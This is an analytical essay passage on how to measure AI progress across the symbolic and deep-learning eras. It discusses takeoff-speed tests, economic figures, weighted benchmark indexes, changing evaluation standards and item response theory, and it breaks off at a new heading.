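Paul Christiano, whose estimates of algorithmic progress Cotra used, argued for this measure in a long online exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021. He regarded "worth a lot of money" as the only general way to tell whether an advance is a big deal that people care about. A sudden gain on an obscure task may mean only that few people had tried it. When a lot of money is at stake, many people have already tried, so the easy gains are gone.

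He also thinks usefulness should grow more steadily than other properties because developers aim at it. The ability to build technology could leap when humans appeared because evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for it. With AI products, a slightly worse one is usually worth nearly as much as the best. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that sum six months earlier would probably have paid for one that transformed the economy and earned its owner enormous profits for those six months.

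This leads to a test for whether AI's rise to overwhelming influence (its "takeoff") is gradual. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts notes that he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. When he wrote, world output was growing by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would involve much faster world growth than any in living memory.

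A comment on the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple version, in which AI can do anything people do and total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
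| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5. Over the four years before it, the total nearly doubles, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this world narrowly passes the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would come as AI went from 12.5 to 125, and the world would fail because the total would have risen by only about 12% over the preceding four years. In this model, the result depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than threefold a year.

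There are few historical cases on which to try the test. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled quickly without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 nearly qualify, since output doubled then but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But output did double within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

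Total output has been almost useless for measuring AI progress so far. Output per head grew at roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, according to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about whether AI will make growth explode. The Logic Theorist, MYCIN and Deep Blue had no visible effect on that rate. Christiano's figures for world growth (4% a year in the late 1990s, 3 to 4% from 2010) show no visible effect from the arrival of deep learning either. An economic measure that covers both symbolic AI and deep learning therefore has to use what AI itself earned or saved.

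### What AI has earned and saved

The best-known figure from the symbolic era comes from XCON, an expert system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's salespeople put each order together from tens of thousands of possible parts. After the company tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON from if-then rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. With XCON, Digital gave away fewer parts to make up for mistakes and assembled machines faster.

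Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article from the late 1980s, and the Middlesex page both put the saving from XCON at $25 million a year. This is a reported estimate, because calculating it requires guessing how many mistakes people would have made without XCON. The figure was still influential. According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology's worth.

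Other claims from the period are less reliable. *AI memories*, a software analyst's recollections, describes a small conference in 1984 at which a man from United Airlines said the airline's flight-pricing system gained it over $100 million a year. That would be four times XCON's saving. The analyst assumed the man had misspoken, but others in the room took him seriously.

Histories of the field usually say that companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI by 1985, most of it on their own AI departments. Time reported that IBM had 50 expert systems running and that an IBM executive expected the number to double every year for the next few years. Du Pont had 200 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. But the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and many of the companies that sold expert systems shrank or failed over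 the next few years.

The sums in the deep learning era are far larger. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sold $15 billion of data-centre products in its financial year to January 2023 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. Adoption has grown more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 4% of firms said in late 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 9% said so in mid-2025.

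| Date | Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Gain from United's pricing system | Over $100 million a year | One listener's memory |
| 1985 | Companies' spending on AI | Over $1 billion a year | Reported estimate |
| Late 1980s | Savings from XCON | $25 million a year | Reported estimate |
| Year to January 2023 | Nvidia's data-centre sales | $15 billion | Audited |
| Year to January 2025 | Nvidia's data-centre sales | $115 billion | Audited |
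| Late 2025 | Claude Code revenue | $1 billion a year | Company-stated |

These figures don't form a series, because XCON's is a saving, the billion dollars in 1985 is spending, and Claude Code's is revenue. The audited figures are the most reliable, but they show what other companies paid for computation, so they measure an input. The record also has almost no figures for the 1990s and 2000s. Statistical methods earned a great deal in those decades inside search engines and fraud detection, but companies booked the money as advertising or banking. Christiano remarked in 2021 that Google alone was about 1% of the US economy, but nobody can say what share of that to credit to AI.

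Broadly, the AI market rose in the 1980s, fell after 1987, and rose much more in the 2020s. AI did not get worse in the late 1980s, so money does not measure ability directly. XCON could configure a computer just as well after the market fell as before. In 1989, members of Digital's own team were still drawing lessons from a decade of such systems in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

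Part of the fall came from progress. A Du Pont manager told Time that the technology had become affordable and that the most sophisticated systems now ran on personal computers. This helped Du Pont but hurt companies that sold Lisp machines. When a capability gets cheaper, revenue from it can fall even as more people use it.

The fall did reveal a weakness, though. XCON's rules described particular products, and according to the Middlesex page, keeping the system working took expensive rewriting. An expert system therefore loses value as the business around it changes, unless someone keeps paying for upkeep. The economic record reflects this loss, which a benchmark that tested XCON on a fixed set of old orders would have missed.

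Revenue also moved less predictably than Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach some starting income below $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling annually from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025, and a single rival product was earning six times as much by then. Christiano's was an offhand guess about one product, and Yudkowsky offered no competing number. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

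### What total output can hide

Yudkowsky accepts that world output is smooth, but he sees this as a problem with using it as the measure. In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra a week later, he said that it sums more small things than almost any other quantity. Most products also pass through several stages, each of which can hold up the rest, so a huge gain at one stage barely moves the total. In his example, computing hardware production is 2.5% of world output and quadruples, which adds 7.5% to the total, or about two years of ordinary growth.

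Prices cause a similar problem. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI can make cheaper and $50 on goods that it can't, and always buy the two in the same proportions. The whole basket then costs $55 if AI cuts the cost of the first half tenfold, and just over $50 if it cuts that cost ten-thousandfold. An AI that is a thousand times better at lowering costs raises measured output by only another 10%.

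Regulation can also keep AI progress from showing up in the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in about a day, and that the years go into getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would add almost no value. He thinks a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is nearly worthless too, although the same car would work well in a new city with fences along the roads. He expects such gains to keep going unused, and output to look normal, until some AI is powerful enough to bypass the economy altogether.

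Revenue is no more reliable a guide. He also noted that what a company can earn from a product differs from what the product is worth to its users. Suppose a programming tool saves each customer $1,000 a month and its only maker charges $500. If five rivals release equally good tools, the price may drop to $20, which would cut revenue per customer by 96% but leave customers better off.

Christiano replied that housing and healthcare, Yudkowsky's favourite examples, are the wrong places to look. He expects AI to transform manufacturing first: chips, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments may forbid this, but he doubts that all of them will. Cotra added that large gains are possible in lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work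 among its own chips, and no regulator had objected.

He also distinguished innovations from industries. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a real innovation but had hardly any economic effect. Aeroplanes became important only after years of improvement, by which time they were an industry. If that is the usual pattern, early prototypes have little economic effect because they aren't much use yet. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive prototype may appear on the margins of a large industry, where it can't be detected from the industry's spending and income.

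In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law permits robotic factories. Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels are worth around a trillion together, and finance is worth more than that. Software is worth nearly half a trillion, and there is almost no regulation of how people write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can relay a machine's advice. Shulman thought that AI able to do all this work would more than double output, even allowing for the sectors that hold the rest back.

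Yudkowsky saw this as a list of cheerful possibilities that left out the disasters of real history. Shulman answered that the growth statistics already include a normal rate of stupidity and failure, and that very powerful AI would still be a huge boost even at that rate. I think Shulman is right that regulation can't explain every missing gain. But his argument concerns AI much stronger than any that existed in 2021. It gives no reason to think that economic output tracked AI progress in the decades when AI was too weak to noticeably affect it.

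One alternative is to measure AI's potential effect on the economy rather than its actual effect. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes this definition before criticising the whole approach. Measuring potential excludes the effects of slow adoption and regulation, but it loses the main advantage of measuring money, which is that somebody has actually counted it. An estimate of potential output depends on a judgement of what the system can do, which the measure was supposed to provide.

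Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on an observation that would matter. Christiano proposed a bet on world output growing by 10% in a single year. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that growth of that size, if it clearly came from AI, would look like Christiano's forecast starting to come true.

### Papers, investment and attendance

The number of AI papers, investment in AI companies and conference attendance look like economic measures and are easier to find than figures for savings. They cover both eras, and rose in the 1980s and again with deep learning. But they measure activity, which can increase without people achieving more.

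Open Philanthropy notes that for 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially, while economic output per head grew at a constant rate. The usual explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so each one takes more people. A chart of researchers, or of their papers, would have shown research speeding up dramatically, even though its effect on growth had not sped up. A count of papers also gives the 2017 paper on the transformer the same weight as one that nobody used.

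Investment measures what investors expect AI to do, even when they have excellent reasons for expecting it. Shulman noted in 2021 that Nvidia's share price had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014, and that it would take still more extraordinary growth to justify the price. Conference attendance also reflects expectations, since people go to learn a promising trade or to hire. Du Pont's figure of 2,000 expert systems was an expectation too, and even if the company had built them all, the count wouldn't show whether any worked as well as XCON.

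## The case that no single number will do

Computation, chess ratings, ability scales and money all track something real about AI, but they show it advancing at different times and by different amounts. It may be a mistake to look for one measure. If AI has several kinds of progress that can move separately, or even in opposite directions, no single quantity can represent them all.

### Tasks and abilities

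Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, contrasted definitions of AI from two of the field's founders. Marvin Minsky defined it as the science of making machines do tasks that would take intelligence if people did them, while John McCarthy defined it as the making of intelligent machines. Someone who follows Minsky will test a program on the task it was built for, which Hernández-Orallo calls task-oriented evaluation. McCarthy's definition requires ability-oriented evaluation, which tests for capacities such as reasoning or learning that help with many tasks, including tasks that are new to the system.

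AI has made impressive progress when measured by the tasks machines can do. Machines overtook people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at cryptography in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s. But no system could do all of these things. Combining the programs in one system that recognises each problem and calls the right program would not make any of them more able. Hernández-Orallo found no agreement that there had been any progress when measured by abilities. Some observers argued that machines were more intelligent than fifty years earlier, while others argued that only their computing power had grown.

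He was writing before large language models, which do many tasks with a single set of weights and make the second view harder to hold now. Even so, informed people could look back over half a century of mostly symbolic AI and disagree about whether anything had improved.

Tests borrowed from psychology don't provide a single measure either. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average. It handled particular kinds of question that they had seen beforehand. A good IQ score predicts a person's success at other mental work, but the program's score didn't predict success at anything else.

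Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested that researchers stop looking for one benchmark and work out how the many benchmarks fit together. His model would have general intelligence at the top, abilities such as vision and language in the middle, and single tasks at the bottom. It would also include causes of progress, such as hardware and researchers' effort. He preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, because the best result on an ordinary computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster measure different things. The amount of human help also matters, since a given performance represents more progress, other things equal, if a non-expert can get it than if a graduate student has to tune the program first.

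The links between the levels are hard to measure. Even if one system is good at language and another at perception, people may not be able to combine them to do the job of a customer service worker, who needs both at once. Brundage described his model in words and left measuring these links to later work.

### Performance and what it costs

Three years later, Brundage and Hernández-Orallo both contributed to a more formal account, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It described each system by its performance and the resources it uses: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network facilities and time.

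Some of these costs are one-time and others recur. Early speech recognisers needed hours of adjustment for each new user, and later ones didn't. Suppose one recogniser costs $1 million to build and $100 per user to adjust, while another costs $5 million to build and needs no adjustment. The first is cheaper below 40,000 users, and the second above. Expert systems had the same problem on a larger scale, because every new field needed its own rules.

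With so many dimensions, a clear comparison is possible only when one system dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto surface. On this account, AI advances when the surface extends in a direction that somebody values, whether through higher performance or the same performance from less data or labour.

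Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this on DeepMind's Go programs, using playing strength, computation and human help, which they measured by the rating of the players a program learned from. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, dominated the earliest AlphaGo. AlphaZero was not on the surface, although people rightly regarded it as a breakthrough. Its merit was that it could learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but generality wasn't one of the three dimensions.

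Adding generality as a fourth dimension would put AlphaZero on the surface, but every added dimension makes it harder for any system to dominate another. If using less training data counts as an advantage, no trained network can dominate a hand-written program, which uses none, however much better the network performs. So deep learning extended the surface a long way in a new direction and left many symbolic programs on it. That seems a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't measure the size of the advance.

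The method also needs records that mostly don't exist. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed the papers on twenty systems that play Atari video games and found that every paper left out hardware and nearly every one left out software. Papers from the 1970s are unlikely to be more complete.

They also count a new approach as progress if it falls slightly below the surface but differs radically from the dominant one, because it may lead further if the dominant one stalls. Neural networks were once in this position. According to *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers turned to them. Anyone who tracked only the best score in those years would have missed neural networks, which later became the dominant approach.

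### When many dimensions become one

The whole list does collapse to a single number for a user whose preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two systems the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if the user likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the user likes A at least as much as C. Such a user can put any finite collection of systems in order and number them, and economists call these numbers utilities. In the simplest case,

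utility = benefit from performance − cost of data − cost of labour − cost of computation − other costs.

Completeness requires that, of any two programs, either one is better or both are equally good, which is a stronger demand than it looks. A hospital may have to choose between a program that is right 65% of the time and explains its advice and one that is right 80% of the time and doesn't. Its managers may be unable to say which is better, yet not think the two are equally good.

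A history of AI also has many users, and their preferences may not combine into one ordering. If one user ranks three systems A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form no consistent ranking, even though each user's do. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe one real reason users differ, which is that a large company may welcome a modest speed-up that takes far more computation, while a start-up has little use for it.

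Even a single user's consistent preferences only rank the systems. The resulting utilities form an ordinal scale, which can't show whether progress sped up because it doesn't measure the size of each improvement. A firm that values systems by expected profit can measure those differences in dollars, but this is again a measure of economic effect.

### How the weights decide the history

Most indexes assume a simpler kind of user, one who takes a weighted average of test scores. Suppose that a symbolic program of 1990 scores 90 on problems of exact search and 10 on language, and a neural system of 2020 scores 50 and 70. Let w be the weight on search, so that language gets 1 − w. The totals are

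symbolic: 90w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 80w

neural: 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

The two systems score the same when 100w = 60, or w = 0.6. The symbolic system ranks above the neural one when search gets more than 60% of the weight, and below it when search gets less.

The weights affect how progress appears over time as well as how the systems rank. The next table adds two hypothetical systems from the years between, whose builders traded a little search ability for a little language ability.

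| Leading system | Search | Language | Total, 60% search | Total, 20% search | Total, 80% search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, symbolic | 90 | 10 | 58 | 26 | 74 |
| 2000, symbolic | 88 | 13 | 58 | 28 | 73 |
| 2010, symbolic | 86 | 16 | 58 | 30 | 72 |
| 2020, neural | 50 | 70 | 58 | 66 | 54 |

The same test results show different trends depending on the weight given to search. With 60% of the weight on search, the total stayed flat for thirty years. With 20%, it rose by 0.2 points a year and then jumped by 36. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of 36 ÷ 0.2 − 10 = 170 years, which counts as large. With 80%, the total fell slowly and then sharply.

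Besides averaging, Hernández-Orallo lists other ways to combine scores, including the worst case, which rates a system by its lowest score, and the best case, which rates it by its highest. Here the worst-case totals rise sharply, from 10 to 13, 16 and 50, while the best-case totals fall from 90 to 88, 86 and 70. He also warns that averages make sense only if the scores are commensurate, meaning that a point on one test is worth a point on another. Marking the language test out of 1,000 instead of 100 would multiply its influence by ten, even if the stated weights stayed the same.

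The score also depends on whether one measures only the leading system or everything available. Someone who keeps the 1990 program for search and uses the 2020 system for language scores 90 and 70, for a total of 82 instead of 58 under the first weighting. But running both systems means paying for both, and someone has to decide which problem goes to which.

The example is artificial, but real comparisons show the same sensitivity. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 study by Dehghani and colleagues, named this familiar problem in machine learning. As *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) summarises it, which model looks superior often depends more on the test set than on the methods. Those comparisons are between models of the same era, which have far more in common than an expert system and a language model.

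### Standards that change with the field

People might still agree on weights if they agreed on what AI should achieve, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to doubt that they will. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argues that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of model solutions, methods and standards, and that a revolution changes the standards along with the theories. The two sides then disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving one, so neither can prove itself better by a test the other must accept.

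Kuhn also claimed that the key terms of a science change meaning in a revolution, and philosophers have attacked this claim more than the rest of his account. Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) does not rely on it. The paper argues that researchers committed to different types of model disagree about how to compare them, and that this disagreement alone rules out a neutral verdict.

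Their main example is AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points below the runner-up's. Deep networks had won four other vision contests in the previous year and a half with much less effect. ImageNet was special partly because of its size. In 2010 it had almost 1.5 million images in 1,000 categories, while the established contest, PASCAL VOC, had about 20,000 images in 20. Deep networks typically need large datasets to do well, and other types of model often beat them on small ones. Researchers who took ImageNet as the decisive test therefore also accepted that systems should compete with as much data and computation as their builders could get.

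A bigger change of standards had come earlier. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), based on interviews with language researchers, describes a small community that judged its programs by demonstrations. One veteran recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, date the change to the late 1980s, when funding had shrunk and the US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. The field now judged programs by their predictive accuracy on example datasets, and no longer by explainability, economy or consistency with theory, which scientists also value.

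The military research agency DARPA set the new norm, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits it with fostering the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. The accuracy standard therefore helped decide which approach won, so it isn't an impartial measure of the two eras. It wasn't arbitrary, because funders had good reasons to want programs that worked on practical problems. But a chart of accuracy measures symbolic AI against a standard that most of its builders were not trying to meet.

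Kuhn's argument about changing standards explains why people weigh accuracy and explanation differently, but it gives no reason to doubt the scores themselves. A defender of expert systems can accept AlexNet's error rate and still think that explanations matter more.

The leading systems may have lost two things in the change. One is guaranteed correctness. Hernández-Orallo describes a "white-box" style of evaluation, in which people study the algorithm itself. For problems that demand a perfect answer, they could sometimes prove that the program would always find it, which left only its time and memory use to measure. As AI took on harder problems, builders settled for approximate answers, and testers turned to "black-box" evaluation, which looks only at behaviour. Black-box testing can't provide such a proof. If a network answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true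 error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), and higher on questions of a different kind.

The other is reasoning that people can inspect. MYCIN could give the rules behind its advice, so a physician who disagreed could point to the rule that was wrong. Nobody can do this with the billions of weights in a large network. Symbolic programs that relied on search were harder to inspect than MYCIN, since a person can hardly follow an analysis of a hundred million chess positions a second.

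These losses concern the most prominent systems, not AI as a whole. People still use theorem provers and mathematical solvers, and a neural network can write a proof for a symbolic program to check. The standards may also be changing again. Lotfi and colleagues think the field is moving from asking whether machines can behave intelligently to asking whether they can do so while remaining interpretable, safe and aligned with human aims. If interpretability becomes important again, the progress of the 2010s will seem smaller than it did at the time.

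### Profiles in place of a score

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes keeping the dimensions separate and divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

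Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, kept private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten scores. If a system outperformed 95% of people in reasoning and 20% in learning, its profile would show both figures instead of an average of 57.5%.

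The framework measures only what a system achieves, whatever its mechanism, so in principle it could cover symbolic programs, though most would score near the bottom in nearly every faculty. It leaves out whether a system's reasoning can be inspected, because that depends on how the system reaches its answers. The percentages also can't show further gains once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

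Profiles don't entirely remove the problem of weights. Someone still has to combine many memory tasks into one figure for memory, and Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to add up the scores or use item response theory. Their examples also treat scoring above the human median in all ten faculties as a significant pattern. This combines the faculties by a worst-case rule, under which one weak faculty outweighs nine strong ones.

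So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, which makes it harder to test memory because a system can look up a historical date on the internet without remembering it.

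### What a weighted index can still do

An index can still be useful without being the only correct one. Governments publish a consumer price index although no two households buy the same goods, and a different basket would give a different rate of inflation. The index is useful because the basket is public and changes slowly, and because people who dislike the basket can calculate their own index. An AI index with published weights could be useful in the same way.

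Imperfect measures have also helped the field a lot. Koch and Peterson, who regret what the accuracy standard pushed out, conclude that AI's most dramatic progress came after researchers adopted narrow evaluation, and largely because of it. A clear score gave quick feedback and let newcomers join in. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that benchmarks worked even though machine learning researchers broke the statisticians' rule of locking test sets away. This is good evidence that a single score can guide research, but weaker evidence that the score measures how far the research has come, since a score can be a useful goal without being an accurate measure of progress.

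Disagreement about weights may also matter less than it appears to from the table. If all reasonable people gave search less than 60% of the weight, they would rank the neural system of 2020 above the symbolic one of 1990 and disagree only about the size of the gap. An index could report the range of weights over which its conclusions hold.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the scores move together, as those of current language models largely do. Suppose a successor to the 2020 system scores 60 on search and 84 on language, up from 50 and 70. Both scores have risen by a fifth, so the total rises by a fifth whatever the weights. But from 1990 to 2020, search fell by 40 points while language rose by 60, so whether the total rose or fell depended on the weights. An index can therefore be quite reliable for comparing systems with similar strengths and still give an arbitrary answer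 when comparing a symbolic program with a neural one.

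## Whether symbolic and neural systems can be placed on one scale

An index needs comparable scores for every system it ranks, but researchers have mostly used different tests for symbolic programs and neural networks. Unless some test or system links the two groups, no statistical method can show how far apart they are.

### Why the gap can be any size

Imagine two symbolic programs, from 1970 and 1985, that took two early tests, and two neural networks, from 2015 and 2025, that took two late ones:

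| System | Early test 1 | Early test 2 | Late test 1 | Late test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 program | 50% | 27% | – | – |
| 1985 program | 73% | 50% | – | – |
| 2015 network | – | – | 50% | 27% |
| 2025 network | – | – | 88% | 73% |

With a slope of 0.1 for every test, item response theory predicts a score of 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 10 points higher and 88% when it is 20 points higher. More than one set of values fits the table perfectly:

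| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 program | 10 | 60 |
| 1985 program | 20 | 70 |
| Early test 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Early test 2 | 20 | 70 |
| 2015 network | 40 | 40 |
| 2025 network | 60 | 60 |
| Late test 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Late test 2 | 50 | 50 |

Both solutions predict all eight scores exactly. In the first, AI gained 20 points between 1985 and 2015. In the second, it lost 30 points over the same period, and the 1985 program is still ahead of the 2025 network.

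The second solution comes from adding 50 to every early ability and every early difficulty. Any other constant c would fit just as well, because

(ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty.

The predicted early scores therefore stay the same, and the late scores don't depend on the early values. The constant c would change only the predicted score of an early program on a late test, or of a late network on an early test, and the table has no such scores. The step from 1985 to 2015 is 20 − c, which can be any number. Giving the early programs more early tests, or the networks more late ones, doesn't narrow down the size of that step.

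If slopes can differ between tests, as they do in Epoch AI's index, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Doubling all the early values and halving the early slopes to 0.05 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the early programs then gain 20 points in 15 years instead of 10 points. So without a link, the scores can't show which era had faster progress.

A single shared score can fix the constant. If the 2015 network also took early test 2 and scored 73%, it would be 10 points above that test's difficulty, and so 10 points above the 1985 program. Fixing the unit requires a second shared result, such as the 2025 network's score on an early test.

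A shared test is informative only if symbolic and neural systems each get some items right and some wrong. Suppose the 52 theorems that Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist count as one test with a slope of 0.1. A modern system that proved 51 of them would be 39 points above the test's difficulty, but one that proved all 52 could be 50 points above it or 5,000. Language models have probably also read proofs of these theorems, so a perfect score might come partly from memory. MYCIN would score zero on almost any modern benchmark, and a zero sets no lower limit on its ability. Chess avoids this problem because old programs still run, and two programs too far apart in strength for a close match can be compared through programs of intermediate strength.

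### Why the eras share so few tests

Symbolic AI researchers usually demonstrated a program to show that it worked. David Chapman, who worked in the field in the 1980s, recalls in his Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that a typical "experiment" consisted of running the program on three small inputs and getting the desired outputs. Researchers could still run a modern system on those inputs, but three cases that the original program's builders had in mind from the start reveal little about ability.

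Some of the best-known problems of the symbolic era were never meant to measure ability. Sussman's anomaly, a puzzle from the 1970s, has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. A planner that completes one of these goals before it considers the other has to undo its own work. The puzzle exposes this flaw clearly, but it is only a single test problem.

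Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, classified 150 of the 160 papers from a leading 1990 conference to find out how common proper testing was. Of these, 89% gave at least one example, but only 42% described trials beyond the examples, and 30% demonstrated performance in any way. Only 24 papers compared the performance of different techniques, and 20 of those dealt with formal models and algorithms, so at most four comparisons involved the large working systems that came closest to practical use. Four papers reported a negative result. Cohen classified every paper himself and nobody checked his judgments, so the percentages are approximate, but he would have had to misread a great many papers to miss a widespread use of shared tests.

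People in the field knew about the problem. Koch and Peterson mention John McCarthy's plea for rigorous evaluation in a 1984 presidential address, and what they call a manifesto on the subject by Paul Cohen and Adele Howe in 1988. Cohen and Howe wanted editors, conference committees and reviewers to insist on evaluation. This happened slowly. Hernández-Orallo cites a count for a conference on AI and law, where the share of papers with no evaluation fell from more than 60% in 1987 to 20% in 2011.

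Researchers had managed without common tests partly because their main funder, DARPA, did not ask for any. It gave a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and they judged presentations by how nervous the speaker seemed and how other researchers reacted.

In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Teams would run their programs on data they had not seen before, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition and had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical system called a hidden Markov model, which won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams, the hidden Markov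 model won by a wide margin.

In this contest, a symbolic system and a learning system took the same test while both were serious contenders, which is rare. Together with later evaluations in which deep networks beat statistical systems, it ranks the three methods in speech recognition, with rules lowest, statistics next and neural networks highest. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the methods are, because the 1987 recordings and the telephone conversations used later are different tests. Measuring those distances would require scores from the same statistical system on both.

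More links like this are hard to find because of when benchmarks became common. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first ones to pattern recognition research in the late 1950s, but describes them as dormant through the 1970s and popular only from the late 1980s. MYCIN was new during that dormant decade. By the time benchmarks had spread, the market for expert systems had collapsed, and few people had a reason to test a twenty-year-old program on them.

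### Whether a shared test would be fair

Even if somebody reran the old programs, people could still disagree about what the results meant, because the programs may have been good at something the test didn't measure. Chapman argues that AI has always borrowed its criteria of progress from at least six fields (science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle) and that there is no common standard for weighing them against each other. For example, scientists ask whether a theory is true, while engineers ask whether a device solves a practical problem within its limits on cost and safety. A program offered as an explanation of how people reason might be excellent as philosophy but useless for solving practical problems.

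Chapman thinks that nearly all of symbolic AI's theories turned out to be false, and that researchers took decades to notice because they were arguing for their ideas instead of testing them. He also sees no scientific progress when a paper reports that a neural network beat last year's score, unless somebody works out why. By his standard, the early demonstrations and the later benchmark scores are both poor evidence of scientific progress, so putting them on one scale would not measure how much anyone had learned about intelligence.

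Critics of the deep learning boom have also argued that part of AI's apparent progress came from people accepting an easier goal, as in machine translation. Early researchers wanted a program to understand a text before translating it. Intelligence agencies were among the main customers, and a mistranslation could cause a diplomatic crisis, so people judged a program by how far it fell short of a perfect translation. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page judges a program by how much better its translation is than none. A program that gets 70% of sentences right meets this standard, though it would have failed the earlier one.

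The argument was stronger when translation systems could only translate. Language models can now also answer questions about a text, which is much closer to what the early researchers wanted. In any case, evaluators can handle a change of standards by scoring the same translations twice, once for gist and once for accuracy. A record that runs from old programs to new ones is valid under either scheme if the same scheme is used throughout.

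Keeping the scoring scheme the same can be difficult even when the cases are fixed. Researchers could give a language model the patients from MYCIN's evaluation and ask specialists to review its choice of drugs, but today's specialists know about drugs and resistant bacteria that nobody knew about in 1979. They would probably mark MYCIN's advice down, and they might reject advice from the model that the original judges would have accepted. For a fair comparison, one panel would have to review both sets of advice using the medical knowledge of one agreed year.

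Like Kuhn's argument, these objections limit what people can infer from the scores but don't show that the scores are wrong. According to *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the opacity of deep learning also made it harder for researchers to judge work by anything except scores.

### Planners against language models

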